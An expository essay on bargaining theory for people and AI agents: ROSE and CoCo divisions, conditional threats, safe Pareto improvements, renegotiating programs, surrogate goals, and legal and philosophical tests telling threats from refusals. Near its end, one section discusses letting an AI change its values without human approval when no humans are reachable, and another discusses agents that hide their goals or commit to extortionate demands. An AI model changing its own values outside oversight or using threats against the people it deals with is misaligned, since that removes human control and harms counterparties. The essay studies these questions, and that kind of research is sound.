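If Alice can also ask for Bob's own money, the ROSE value does change. Bob used to reject any deal that cost him money, but now he would pay up to $20 to get one. Alice can therefore claim $30 when she goes first, and her ROSE value rises to $15. In this theory, the disagreement point only limits how much each side can demand. If two people have settled on a division and then learn that sharks will eat them if they disagree, Diffractor advises them to change nothing unless the old disagreement point was limiting one side's demands.

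This leads to a test that an agent can apply with little calculation. A deal should give each side at least as much as it would get on average if a coin toss decided who set the terms, with the winner limited to terms the loser would accept. In the printer sale, the firm would set the price at $800 and the seller would set it at $1,000, so the firm would save $100 on average. A price of $960 fails the test because the firm saves only $40.

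The test also works when the sides can't pay each other. Suppose Alice rates one plan at 10 and a second at 0, while Bob rates them at 4 and 5, and both get 0 if they disagree. Nash's original bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains, selects the first plan with certainty. Bob gets 4, whereas the ROSE solution, a coin toss between the plans, would give him 4.5 on average. Nash's solution puts Bob at a disadvantage because he cares far more about avoiding a breakdown than about which plan they follow.

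### Threats with a condition attached

Diffractor calls the rule threat-resistant rather than threat-proof because the theorem covers only destructive actions that do the same damage whatever the other side does. Extortionists usually threaten harm that the victim can avoid by giving in, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Suppose Bob chooses between two projects. The first is worth $10 to him and nothing to Alice, and the second is worth $2 to him and $6 to her. If Alice can only make payments, ROSE gives Bob the full $10. Now suppose she can also set a trap that costs him $100 if he chooses the first project and nothing if he chooses the second. When she goes first, she sets the trap and can claim $6. When Bob goes first, he chooses the first project, and she then has no reason to hurt him. The trap raises her ROSE value from $0 to $3.

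A trap that cost him $1,000 would gain her no more than that. Under ROSE, as Diffractor puts it, the reward for such a threat is proportional to what the threatener gets out of it, not to how much it hurts the other side. The threatener also gains less because the other side gets a turn to go first. If both sides had perfect conditional threats, the result would be an even mixture of the two sides' favourite outcomes, which is the same as the coin toss.

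This limit depends on treating payments between the players as outside the game. If Alice's offers can include a demand for $20 of Bob's own money, and she can set the button to go off only if he refuses, she can claim $30 by going first. Her ROSE value is then $15, the same as under CoCo, and a stronger button would raise it further. The threat in Baumann's example has this form.

One commenter doubts that a rule should resist conditional threats at all. If a thief can enter the commenter's house and take some gold, the commenter can defend it and make stealing much worse for the thief. The thief can avoid this harm too by choosing not to steal, and nobody wants a rule under which he ignores it. Another commenter says that conditional threats are hard to tell apart from conditional bonuses. Refusing any offer below $5 has the same form as a threat, since the proposer loses money only if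 he offers less. A rule that disregarded every conditional harm would also disregard ordinary refusals.

Diffractor later announced a new candidate rule that would avoid the problem, but found that it didn't. Diffractor then reported another that provably avoids it, though much remains to be worked out.

### Bread already baked

Another commenter describes a baker who can either give Alice a loaf he has already baked or throw it away. Both choices are worth the same to him, so under ROSE she owes him one cent. If the loaf is worth $4 to her, under CoCo he would get $2, because throwing the bread away counts as a threat. Kalai and Kalai's player who can make a $1 sacrifice is in the same position as the baker. She makes a $1 profit under CoCo, while under ROSE she only gets back her dollar plus a cent.

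The commenter suggests that the baker call Alice before he starts. If the ingredients cost $1, she would agree to pay $1.01, or $2.02 if there was only an even chance that she would want the bread. That covers his costs, but he still makes almost no profit.

The result depends on what the baker is allowed to do. If he can post a price and refuse to sell for less, he can claim the full $4 when he goes first, and they split the value evenly. Diffractor treats ordinary haggling this way, so a widget worth $5 to one person and $13 to another sells for $9. Bob's $5 in the ultimatum game also depends on his being able to set a minimum. If he can only accept every offer or refuse every offer, *B* is zero and Alice gets the whole $10.

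So before ROSE can produce a number, someone has to decide whether holding out for a price is one of a player's ordinary moves. That decision is close to the original question of whether a refusal is legitimate or a threat.

### An offer below the computed share

If Bob computes that his share is $5 and Alice offers him $3, ROSE doesn't determine what he should do. He could use Yudkowsky's random refusals, with $5 as his standard. Diffractor also derives ROSE a second way, using this idea. Each side considers what it would leave the other if it went first, treats that as the other's fair share, and would block anything more if talks failed. The two then see how much this would waste, and split what they gain by agreeing.

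But a division's attractive properties don't show that an agent should accept a loss to enforce it. One commenter reads the theory as answering two other questions: which norm would give agents good incentives if they all followed it, and which division two strangers might both think of. Diffractor acknowledges having no argument that derives the rule from more basic assumptions about how agents behave. Alice may sincerely follow CoCo and conclude that Bob owes her $15, but Bob can object that her rule rewards people for building weapons, even though she has already built hers.

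Alice and Bob might also both follow ROSE and still disagree. When players can't pay each other, a single bargaining problem may have several ROSE solutions, and Alice and Bob will prefer different ones. Diffractor suggests that they bargain again over which solution to use, with a better disagreement point each time, so that they soon argue only over tiny amounts. This is a conjecture, and commenters have objected that a round might not eliminate any of the remaining solutions, or that one obstinate player could threaten the whole agreement to gain the last tiny amount.

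Bob also has to know what Alice could do and what each outcome is worth to her, just as the purchasing agent needed to know the seller's costs. Kalai and Kalai extend CoCo to players with private information, as long as the facts become known afterwards. That includes a private weather forecast, but not someone's private pleasure in a painting. Diffractor lists a similar extension of ROSE as an open problem.

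Alice can still press the button even if Bob leaves it out of his calculation. If she has committed to pressing it whenever he refuses, turning down $3 costs him $23. Ignoring buttons is worthwhile only if people in Alice's position expect it early enough to be deterred from building one or from committing to press it.

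## Making conflict cheaper without agreeing on fairness

Alice may believe one bargaining rule entitles her to $15 while Bob believes another entitles him to $5, and neither has an argument that must convince the other. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies catastrophic conflict between AI systems, think even very capable agents may keep disagreeing like this. They suggest leaving each side's demands unchanged and reducing the damage when the demands clash.

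*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) borrows an example from the political scientist Robert Powell in which two countries dispute a territory that they can't divide. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each country, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 30 by fighting. War then gives the first country an average of 30 (60 − 30) and the second an average of 10 (40 − 30). If both trust a computer simulation that gives the same odds, they can run it once and let the simulated winner take the territory, which raises their averages to 60 and 40. The stronger country keeps its advantage, and the two don't have to agree on who deserves the land.

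### Safe Pareto improvements

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version of the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), gave it a general definition. They consider principals who hand a game over to representatives and can't predict, even as a matter of probability, how the representatives will play it. Write Γ for the game, Π(Γ) for the outcome the representatives reach, and **u** for the principals' own payoffs. The principals can instead give the representatives a changed game, Γˢ, with fewer options or a different way of scoring the outcomes. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

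**u**(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

So no principal may end up worse off under the changed game, however the representatives play, and a better average isn't enough.

In the main example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission. A commission can raise an army and either demand the desert or only defend its own borders. Without an army, it can either send its leader to demand the desert or make no demand. If both countries send armies, they fight a devastating war, but nobody fights if both send only their leaders. Because an armed country can invade an unarmed one, each commission does better to raise an army whatever the other does.

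Now suppose both countries forbid their commissions to raise armies, and reward them as if a clash between the two leaders were a war. The commissions face the same decision as before with different labels. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if only the labels differ. Under these assumptions, the leaders clash exactly when the armies would have fought, and a country yields exactly when it would have before. Each country has to make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, because otherwise it could face an army without having one.

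This requires each side to see the other's instructions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that the parties can check by watching what happens afterwards, such as a promise to disarm.

The definition compares the changed game only with the default. A country might do better than under either by ordering its commission to demand the desert no matter what, and Oesterheld has acknowledged that this leaves a gap in the justification for such schemes. A scheme that improves on any strategies the two sides might have chosen would close this gap.

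### Two demands for 60

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) attempt this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, using what they call renegotiation. Suppose Alice and Bob bargain over 100 units through computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program demands 60, and both sides get nothing if the demands total more than 100. A renegotiating program works as follows.

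1. It reads the other program. If the other doesn't renegotiate, it sticks to its ordinary strategy and demands 60.
2. If the other does renegotiate, it works out what the two ordinary strategies would do against each other. If they would reach a deal that wastes nothing, it carries out that deal.
3. If they would clash, it compares two lists, one from each side, of the fallback outcomes that side would accept.
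4. If the lists overlap, both programs carry out an outcome that is on both. If not, the clash goes ahead.

Alice and Bob could each list only their favourite outcome and be stuck again. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and colleagues find each side's worst deal among those that waste nothing. Suppose the only such deals split 100 units 60/40 or 40/60, but the two sides can also throw units away. Each side's worst deal gives it 40. Each then lists every outcome that gives the other side exactly 40 and itself at least 40. The only outcome on both lists is 40 each. They lose 20 units instead of all 100, and each gets at least as much as it would have got by conceding.

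Alice has a reason not to offer Bob more than 40. If her list also included an outcome that gave him 50, he could strike everything else off his own list and hold out for it. An outcome that gives him 40 is no better for him than conceding, so it gives him no reason to bargain harder.

The figure of 40 depends on which deals are available. If the two can divide the units in any way, the worst deal for Alice is giving Bob all 100. The guaranteed minimum is then zero, which they already get from a clash. They may still agree on a better fallback, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one. The theorem is most useful when a clash is worse than total surrender, as in a war that ruins both countries.

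### Whether each side would join

Renegotiation can't hurt either side as long as their ordinary strategies stay the same, but each still has to choose it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each side does at least as well by including these fallback outcomes, whatever it expects the other to demand and even if that expectation is wrong. In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first principal values slot 1 at 3 and slot 2 at 1, the second has the opposite preference, and both value slot 3 at 1. Each assistant is confident that the other will give way, so each insists on its own principal's favourite slot and no meeting takes place. With renegotiation, they would meet in slot 3.

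The proof requires the two sides to know each other's payoffs, read each other's programs exactly, and choose their programs independently. When two programs seem equally good to an agent, it has to pick the more accommodating one. The two sides also need a rule for choosing among the outcomes on both lists, though either side can adjust its list to suit whichever rule they use.

The most doubtful condition is that each side must be certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists two problems. Bob might not study Alice's program closely, and might simply bargain harder against anyone who uses such schemes, even though he would gain nothing by punishing Alice for offering him outcomes no better than conceding. The 2024 program also offers its fallback to every renegotiator, including one that has raised its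 demands, so an opponent risks little by demanding more. Making the offer conditional seems to solve the second problem, but the researchers still have to confirm this formally.

### Threats against something harmless

A surrogate goal can reduce the damage from conflict even if the other side doesn't adopt one. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Baumann imagines a woman who fears death threats and decides to care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across ever exists. If she cares about this enough, an extortionist will threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill her. She may still pay, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she survives.

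Bob could protect his $10,000 from Alice's button in the same way. He would hand his affairs to an agent that regards the sphere as slightly worse than losing the $10,000, and Alice would have to be able to verify this. She would then do better to threaten the agent with the sphere instead. If the agent refused and she carried out the threat, she would have spent her money, but Bob would still have the $10,000.

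The cost of making a sphere affects whether Alice threatens Bob. If Bob pays 30% of the time, Alice's threat to press her $500 button isn't worth making. But if a sphere costs her only $100, she gains $300 on average from her $1,000 demand and loses $70 on spheres, so the threat is worth making. If a sphere costs more than $500, she has less reason to switch from the button. Baumann therefore wants surrogate goals to be "threatener-neutral", leaving threats exactly as attractive as before. This is hard to achieve because, as Baumann (2019) observes in *Surrogate goals and private information*, only the threatener may know how much each threat would hurt her reputation or how other people would react.

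The Center on Long-Term Risk has a version that adjusts for cost without changing the agent's values. The agent gives in to a threat to make a sphere as often as it would give in to an equally credible threat against the money, if both threats cost the threatener the same amount. If a sphere costs $100, Bob's agent pays less than one time in eleven, because a $100 button would be unprofitable only if he paid that rarely.

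Alice might also threaten the sphere and the money together. An agent that has adopted the goal has a motive to hide it or get rid of it, because other people can exploit its dislike of spheres. Yudkowsky objected that this makes such an agent unstable. Baumann thinks the agent could commit to keeping the goal, though he is unsure how. He also considers a goal that becomes active only when someone makes a threat, so that it never interferes with ordinary business. The agent would then have to distinguish threats from offers of trade, which he calls quite difficult.

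### A refusal that destroys less

If the players of an ultimatum game can split the $10 in any way, renegotiation again guarantees them no more than a rejection does, so it doesn't reduce the loss from a plain refusal. It would help if Alice also had her $20 button, because the fallback would at least leave the button unpressed.

The players could still agree on a milder refusal. Suppose a rejected offer leaves each of them with $4 and destroys only $2. A proposer who is certain that the responder will reject $3 still prefers to offer $5, but proposers are seldom certain. If she accepts $3 with probability *q*, he expects 7*q* from offering it in the ordinary game, which is more than $5 only if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. With the milder refusal he expects 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*), which is more than $5 if *q* is above 1/3. He will therefore offer $3 on much weaker evidence that she'll accept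 it.

The calculation assumes that she responds as if a rejection still destroyed everything. But she would get $4 by rejecting $3, so she would always reject it. The change would therefore have raised her demands as well as lowered his offers.

A surrogate goal could preserve the deterrent for the agents while sparing their principals the lost sale. Suppose the firm and the printer seller both use agents that treat a rejected price as a lost sale, even though the printer is still sold at the rejected price of $960. Both principals do better than with no sale, and the seller's agent has as much reason as before to ask for $900. But the refusal doesn't deter the seller himself, who makes $160 either way, so he has reason to choose an agent that asks for $960, or even $999.

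### Keeping demands where they were

Making conflict less destructive can also lead both sides to demand more. Suppose Alice and Bob are bargaining over 100 units, and each can demand 60 or settle for 40. Alice thinks Bob will demand 60 with probability *q*. Settling gives her 40 for certain. If they both get nothing when both demand 60, demanding 60 gives her 60(1 − *q*) on average, which beats settling only when *q* is below a third. If they each get 40 instead, demanding 60 gives her 60(1 − *q*) + 40*q* on average, which is never less than 40. She might as well demand 60, and so might Bob. If both do so where one would previously have settled, their total falls from 100 units to 80.

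One response is to keep clashes fairly damaging. A commenter on *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which DiGiovanni published in June 2026, proposes that each side destroy whatever the other takes beyond the share it was willing to leave, plus half a unit for every unit by which it ends up short of its own demand. Two demands for 51 would leave each side with 47, and two demands for 60 would leave each with 20. A side that gave way to a demand for 60 would still get 40, so reckless demands would still risk a large loss, while a small disagreement would waste only a little.

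The Center on Long-Term Risk would prefer each side to demand what it would have demanded without the scheme, and considers two ways to define this. Under participation independence, Alice demands the same amount whether or not Bob takes part, so joining doesn't weaken his position. Under foreknowledge independence, Alice demands what she would have demanded if she had known from the start that Bob would stay out.

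She can meet the first condition and still fail the second. Suppose she demands 60 from everyone, whether they join or not, because she expects most people to join, which would make clashes with them much less destructive. If she had known Bob would stay out, she would have demanded 50. Bob therefore faces a higher demand, and because he hasn't joined, a clash with her would be as destructive as ever. The Center's researchers haven't settled whether agents need to satisfy the second condition.

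If Alice's program is readable, Bob could check the first condition by seeing what it would do against someone who stays out. The second is harder to check because it concerns how she chose the program. A company might train bolder agents over several years because it expects failed bargains to do it little harm, without leaving any trace of that reason in their code. The Center's researchers ask whether surrogate goals could help. If Alice hands all her bargaining to an agent with a surrogate goal before she makes any other commitment, the agent sets its demands while it still has something to lose from a clash. Bob would then need to verify only the goal and the handover.

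### Commitments made too early

If surrogate goals work only when an agent adopts them before making other commitments, the agent could lose the chance to use one. The 2026 agenda is largely about preventing this. In its example, developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution, but if a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center's researchers suggest an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and think it would add very little risk. Developers might reasonably want more evidence before adding it.

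DiGiovanni's June 2026 model describes how early commitments shape a bargain. It has two phases, and the second begins once each agent knows which program the other has committed to. In the first phase, the agents can restrict the programs they will later use, prepare by thinking or developing new abilities, and open or close the channels through which they learn of each other's commitments. Alice might commit to a program that demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half. In the second phase, the programs state their demands and what they will do if talks fail.

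She might also close her channel so that Bob can't influence her by committing first. Bob may do the same, and they could then make incompatible commitments without knowing it. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, since each may be wrong about what the other will do. He leaves out bluffing, private information, reputation and the choices of human developers. The model therefore fits a purchasing agent less well than it fits two powerful AI systems that meet only once.

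The Center on Long-Term Risk also plans to test current AI models for mistakes that could rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). A model might recommend an irreversible commitment without considering safer ones, or reject a scheme because it misunderstands the other side's incentives. It might also misdescribe what the scheme does, or treat a question that experts dispute as settled. The agenda describes these tests but reports no results. The researchers offer only their impression that, in the first half of 2026, models were "mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs", even with a lot of background material, although the models helped with some tasks. Difficulty with the theory is only weak evidence of how a model would bargain.

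### Whether capable agents need the help

Critics doubt that anyone needs to work on this now, because an AI system capable of fighting a catastrophic war should also be able to see that simulating the war would do less damage. A commenter on *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* similarly thinks that a sufficiently advanced AI could set up a surrogate goal for itself.

The Center's researchers agree that such systems will probably use these schemes without help, but don't think this is certain enough to rely on. AI systems may become more capable in general without reasoning carefully about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining, and a bad early commitment could still bind later systems.

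Capable agents will probably discover the idea, as the critics say, since Clifton's example needs only a little arithmetic. But an agent that discovers it late may already have committed to fighting for 60 units. Even if it can still offer a less damaging fight, the other side may be unable to tell whether the agent would have demanded 60 if it had expected a real fight.

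## What separates a refusal from a threat

Several policies described so far work only if an agent can recognise a threat. Game theorists, lawyers and philosophers have proposed tests for telling threats from ordinary bargaining. Under nearly all of these tests, Alice is making a threat when she says she will press her button unless Bob pays her $1,000. It is much harder to find a test that separates a responder who refuses anything under $5 out of $10 from one who refuses anything under $9.

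### Acts that hurt both sides

Game theory textbooks define a threat by its payoffs. Alice threatens Bob if she says she will respond to a certain action of his by doing something that leaves them both worse off than if she held back. If her response would benefit her, Bob already has reason to expect it, and telling him about it is only a warning.

Under this definition, all three cases are threats, because each declared act would cost both sides money.

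An agent usually knows what a refusal would cost its principal, so it can tell whether it is making a threat. In the printer example, the usual supplier charges $1,000 and another seller asks $960. If the firm's agent says it won't pay more than $900, it is making a threat, because refusing $960 would cost the firm $40. If a third shop sold the same printer for $930, refusing $960 would save the firm $30, and the agent would be giving a warning. The seller might welcome the warning, since he could still lower his price in time.

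Calling something a "threat" here doesn't imply blame. In an example from Schiller's *Is that a threat?*, a group of friends is choosing a film, and one says he'll go home if the others buy tickets for *Moonlight*. None of them, including him, wants him to go home. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions criminal prosecution as a "legitimate" threat, and it also fits the textbook definition because the public pays for the trial and the prison.

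Schiller also separates threats from announcements. A threat leaves the listener a way to prevent the act, whereas a torturer who tells his prisoner what comes next is only announcing it. On that account, a responder who silently turns down $1 has not threatened the proposer, who can no longer change his offer. She makes a threat only if he learns the lowest offer she will accept before he makes his offer.

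The textbook definition also covers people who resist threats. Suppose Bob announces that he never pays, and Alice threatens him anyway and presses the button. His refusal leaves them both worse off than if he had paid, so his announcement was a threat as well. Yudkowsky's random refusals are threats for the same reason. But the definition leaves out a robber who would be safer with her victim dead, since she loses nothing by shooting him. (He then has little reason to hand over his money, because she would want to shoot him afterwards as well. She would have to promise not to.)

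Whether a responder is making a threat or giving a warning can also depend on how she feels. Someone who dislikes unfairness enough to prefer nothing to $2 isn't hurting herself by refusing it, so she is giving a warning. The same is true of someone who sincerely believes she deserves $9 and would rather have nothing than $7.

### Worse off than the default

Stuart Armstrong's model adds a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The extortionist can do nothing, which produces the default outcome, or make a threat. The victim then gives in or resists, and if he resists, she carries out the threat or drops it. The situation is extortion if four conditions hold.

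1. The extortionist does best if the victim gives in.
2. Giving in leaves the victim worse off than the default.
3. Carrying out the threat leaves the extortionist worse off than dropping it, and worse off than the default.
4. Carrying out the threat leaves the victim worse off than the default.

In the button case, the default is that both keep their $10,000, and all four conditions hold. Alice does best if Bob pays, Bob loses money if he pays, he also loses money if she presses the button, and pressing it would cost her $500.

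With the refusals, the proposer is the possible victim, and his default is less obvious. If it is "no deal", he starts with nothing. Giving in leaves him with $5 or $1, depending on the responder, and a rejection leaves him no worse off, so neither refusal is extortion. But the default could instead be the offer he would have made if the responder had kept quiet. If that offer is $1 and she would have accepted it, he starts with $9. Both refusals are then extortion, because giving in to either responder leaves him with less than $9, and a rejection costs him all $9 and the responder $1.

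A default of $5 each does separate the $5 refusal from the $9 one. Relative to that default, the proposer loses nothing by agreeing to an even split, but he loses $4 by giving in to a demand for $9. In general, if the default is some division of the $10, a threshold is extortion exactly when it is higher than the responder's share in that division, so whoever chooses the default in effect chooses her fair share. For the $9 threshold to count as extortion and the $5 threshold not to, the default has to give her at least $5 and less than $9.

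Armstrong points out that people can extort fair treatment, and he doesn't offer his model as a test of fairness. Many of the boycotts of the American civil rights movement, he notes, would count as extortion on some views of the default. The boycotters gave up things they would otherwise have bought, which left both them and the businesses worse off, until the businesses changed their policies. The four conditions hold if the default is business as usual, but if it is equal treatment, giving in left the businesses no worse off than they should have expected to be.

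When people disagree about what the default is, they tend to choose the one that suits them. If management wants to cut pay, the union can say that decent pay is the company's long-standing policy, and management can say that the company has always been meant to make a profit. When firefighters strike, the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans assumed that there would be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviet government assumed that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey.

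A negotiator can also try to change the default during the talks by saying that he would happily agree but can't control his army, or that his president is crazy and needs some concession. He presents the harm as something that will happen by itself unless the other side helps him prevent it. A sales agent that says its instructions don't allow a price below $960 does something similar.

Armstrong thinks having a known default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust their expectations to it. This is sensible advice for a marketplace, whose operator could publish a default for all the agents that trade there, but an agent negotiating with a stranger has no operator to publish one.

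### Better off known not to respond

A commenter on Armstrong's model suggested that a demand is extortion if the target would be better off being known as someone who doesn't respond to such demands, and an offer of trade if he would be better off being known as someone who does.

Suppose a neighbour plays loud music and will turn it down for $10. If he loves loud music, he would keep playing it even if the person next door were known never to pay, so he is offering a trade. If he plays it only to be paid, that reputation would make him stop, so he is extorting money, even though the noise and the price are the same. Alice is also extorting Bob, since she wouldn't bother to threaten him if he were known never to pay, and Bob would keep his $10,000.

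The test works badly when two people are dividing a gain. Suppose every responder knows that a certain proposer offers $1 whatever they say. Responders who care only about money will accept, so he keeps $9 instead of the $5 or $1 he would have kept by meeting a responder's threshold. By this test, refusing anything below $5 and refusing anything below $9 are both extortion. But the proposer's offer of $1 is extortion too, because he would offer more if he knew that the responder never accepts $1. Even an offer of $5 is extortion, because she would get $9 if he knew that she refuses $5.

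The commenter seems to have noticed something like this, and remarks that it would be nice if trading partners didn't commit to taking 90% of the gains from trade, or even 10%. Everyone would prefer the other side to have made no commitment, however modest, so we can't use that preference to tell which commitments are excessive.

Other forum users had tried a similar definition and soon found counterexamples. In one, a woman who does all the housework finally tells her flatmate that she will go on strike unless he does half. The definition counts her ultimatum as extortion because he would have been better off if she had known from the start that he would never clean, at least if she had then carried on alone. It also counts it as extortion when a woman would kick, scratch and shout if anyone tried to take her handbag, because a thief would do better if she knew he would take the bag whatever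 she did.

The commenter who proposed the handbag example compares the woman in it with a child who throws a tantrum in every shop until he gets a toy. Both use the prospect of trouble to get their way, and both would do worse against someone visibly determined to ignore it. The commenter distinguishes them by entitlement, since the woman is keeping something she has a right to and the child has no right to the toy. That seems correct, but it relies on knowing who is entitled to what, which is the question the test was supposed to help answer in the ultimatum game.

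### What would have happened without the threat

Courts face a similar problem when someone obtains an agreement by threatening to do something lawful. They enforce some of these agreements and not others. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes a single test to explain the difference. A threat is contrived if the person would not have carried out the act had they been unable to make any threat. If they would have done it anyway, they have given an uncontrived warning.

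Suppose a builder has agreed to finish a house for $100,000 and now says he will stop unless the client pays $110,000. If his costs have risen so much that he would otherwise walk away and face a lawsuit, the warning helps them both, because the client would rather pay the extra $10,000 than lose the house. If he would have finished the job anyway, the threat makes her pay $10,000 more for a house she would have had for $100,000. Allowing such threats would make clients warier of hiring builders, which is bad for builders too. Elhauge therefore wants courts to void agreements obtained by such contrived threats, if carrying out the threat would have left the victim significantly worse off.

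The test requires ranking three outcomes. In 2010 the US Congress threatened to withdraw all of a state's existing Medicaid funds if the state didn't expand the programme, which provides public health insurance for people on low incomes. Congress preferred the expanded programme to the existing one, and the existing one to none at all. It would have cut the existing funds only to pressure the states, so this threat was contrived, and the Supreme Court disallowed it. The Court let Congress withhold the additional money from states that didn't expand, since Congress would not have paid that money for anything else.

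A responder who cares only about money prefers $1 to nothing, so she would accept $1 if she couldn't tell the proposer her threshold. Her refusal to accept less than $5 is therefore contrived, and so is a refusal to accept less than $9. Alice's threat is also contrived, because she prefers having $10,000 to having $9,500. But some responders would rather have nothing than $1 and would refuse it even if nobody could find out, as many people did in Yamagishi's experiments on private rejection. Their refusals are warnings, and so are those of a responder who would sincerely rather have nothing than less than $9.

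Elhauge stresses that a contrived threat need not be a bluff. People may carry one out to protect their reputation, to avoid losing face, or because they have deliberately committed themselves in advance. Schelling's house buyer, who bet $5,000 that he wouldn't pay more than $16,000, would rather walk away than pay $17,000. His threat is still contrived because he made the bet only to bargain with it. The same distinction applies to an agent's spending limit. If a firm has only $900 to spend, its agent is giving a warning when it mentions the limit. If the firm could afford more but chose $900 to push the price down, the agent is making a contrived threat, even though the seller hears the same words. Elhauge cites a 1986 federal appeals court decision that dealt with this problem by requiring the party who wants to change the contract to have a reason outside its control.

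Rescuers are a harder case. Suppose a man will pull a drowning child out of a pond only if a bystander pays him $1,000. If he would have saved the child anyway, his threat to walk on is contrived. If he would have walked on because he cares nothing for the child, he is giving a warning, and the payment saves a life. The test therefore favors the callous man over the decent one. A forum user who had reached a similar test noticed that people could gain by making themselves callous, so that their threats would look like offers. The user suggested asking whether the man would have become callous if he hadn't expected people to pay. Elhauge treats the buyer's bet the same way, but this approach requires knowing how the man became callous.

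Elhauge discusses a rescue case from 1849, when three whaling ships came upon a fourth, stranded on rocks in the Arctic just before winter, and bought its oil very cheaply. The oil was sold at an auction of sorts, but there was more of it than the three ships could carry, so they had no need to outbid each other. Their owners argued that the stranded ship was still better off than if nobody had taken any oil. The Supreme Court rejected this argument and refused to enforce the sale. Salvage law set a rate for such rescues, and the three ships would still have made a large profit at that rate, so they would have taken the oil without any threat.

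The Court used the salvage rate as the baseline instead of "no deal". Elhauge says the result "depends critically" on having a known price of this kind. A market price works equally well. A seller who won't go below the market price is giving a warning, because he can sell to someone else. This holds even for very harsh terms. In Greece in 1942, a woman borrowed drachmas worth about $25 and promised to repay $2,000 after the war, and a Texas court enforced the promise. Elhauge defends the decision because nobody had shown that the lender was charging more than others did at the time.

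When one buyer values something more than anyone else does, the market price no longer settles whether a refusal is a threat, because the two sides still have a gain to divide. Elhauge concedes that the test is then "not helpful". In the printer example, the seller would take $800 if he couldn't insist on more, and the firm would pay $1,000 if it couldn't insist on less. Any price above $800 therefore reflects a contrived threat by the seller, and any price below $1,000 reflects one by the firm, so a price of $900 reflects both. Courts still enforce such contracts because both sides are better off than they would be without a deal. The ultimatum game consists entirely of a gain to divide, so the test can't distinguish the $5 refusal from the $9 one either.

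Blackmail shows another limit. Armstrong describes a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them to the couple for a high price. Elhauge would ask what she would have done if she couldn't sell them to the couple. Her threat to publish is contrived if she would have thrown the pictures away, but if she is a reporter who would have published them, she is giving a warning. The law may still forbid the sale, because selling the pictures to the couple keeps information from others with an interest in it, especially if the pictures show a crime.

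But perhaps the photographer has no thought of blackmail and works near places where couples meet because photographers who work elsewhere can't make a living and have left the trade. Even so, in a world without such sales she would probably have a different job. AI agents can develop in the same way. If developers keep whichever agents earn the most, they may end up with one that refuses every offer below $9, even when nobody is watching and it has nothing to gain. The refusal is uncontrived for that agent but contrived for the developers, who would not have kept the agent if its refusals hadn't raised other people's offers.

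### Expected and moral baselines

Philosophers have mostly argued about coercion, which many of them define as getting someone to do something by a threat. Much of the debate goes back to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". In his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises it, one person coerces another if he credibly tells her that an act of hers will have a consequence that makes the act less attractive, he does so to stop her, and she refrains partly for that reason.

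Ordinary business fits this pattern too. A travel agent who provides holidays only to people who pay makes not paying less attractive. Nozick therefore distinguished threats from offers by a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A robber leaves people who refuse him worse off than they would normally be, but the travel agent doesn't, because people don't normally get free holidays.

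"Expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day offers to skip the beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat. Under Elhauge's test, it is only a warning, because the owner would have beaten the slave anyway. Elhauge argues that the law should punish such conduct directly, and that forbidding people to make deals to avoid it only ensures that it happens.

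The predicted baseline, which compares the result of a refusal with what the proposer should expect, comes closer than the other tests to separating the two refusals without a theory of fairness. In the acceptance figures that Yudkowsky quotes, most responders refuse $3 or less, most accept $4, and nearly all accept $5. A proposer who offers $1 should expect a refusal, so a responder who refuses it leaves him no worse off than usual. A responder who demands at least $9 would refuse $5, which does leave him worse off than usual. A responder who demands at least $5 leaves him worse off than usual only by refusing $4.

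However, the result depends on local habits. Among the Machiguenga, who refused only one low offer in Henrich's experiments, refusing $1 would be a threat. Even if people there also thought that a proposer ought to give half, Nozick's rule would use the baseline the proposer prefers, in which he keeps $9. The rule protects the person being threatened, who is the slave in Nozick's example but here is the proposer who made the low offer. If AI agents come to do most of the bargaining, their behavior will determine what is normal, so a developer whose agents all held out for $9 could eventually call that normal.

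The course handout *Coercion* (2026) describes another objection, from Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected to be, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which is what would happen without the speaker's involvement. Bob would keep his $10,000 without Alice, so she is threatening him. The proposer would get nothing without a responder to accept his offer, so neither refusal is a threat.

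A forum user put nearly the same idea in terms of regret. People are glad to have met a trader who sells them something they need, but wish they had never met an extortionist. A protection racket, unlike an insurer, has to cause a fire occasionally, or at least be able to. A proposer left with $1 may be annoyed, but is still a dollar better off for having met the responder.

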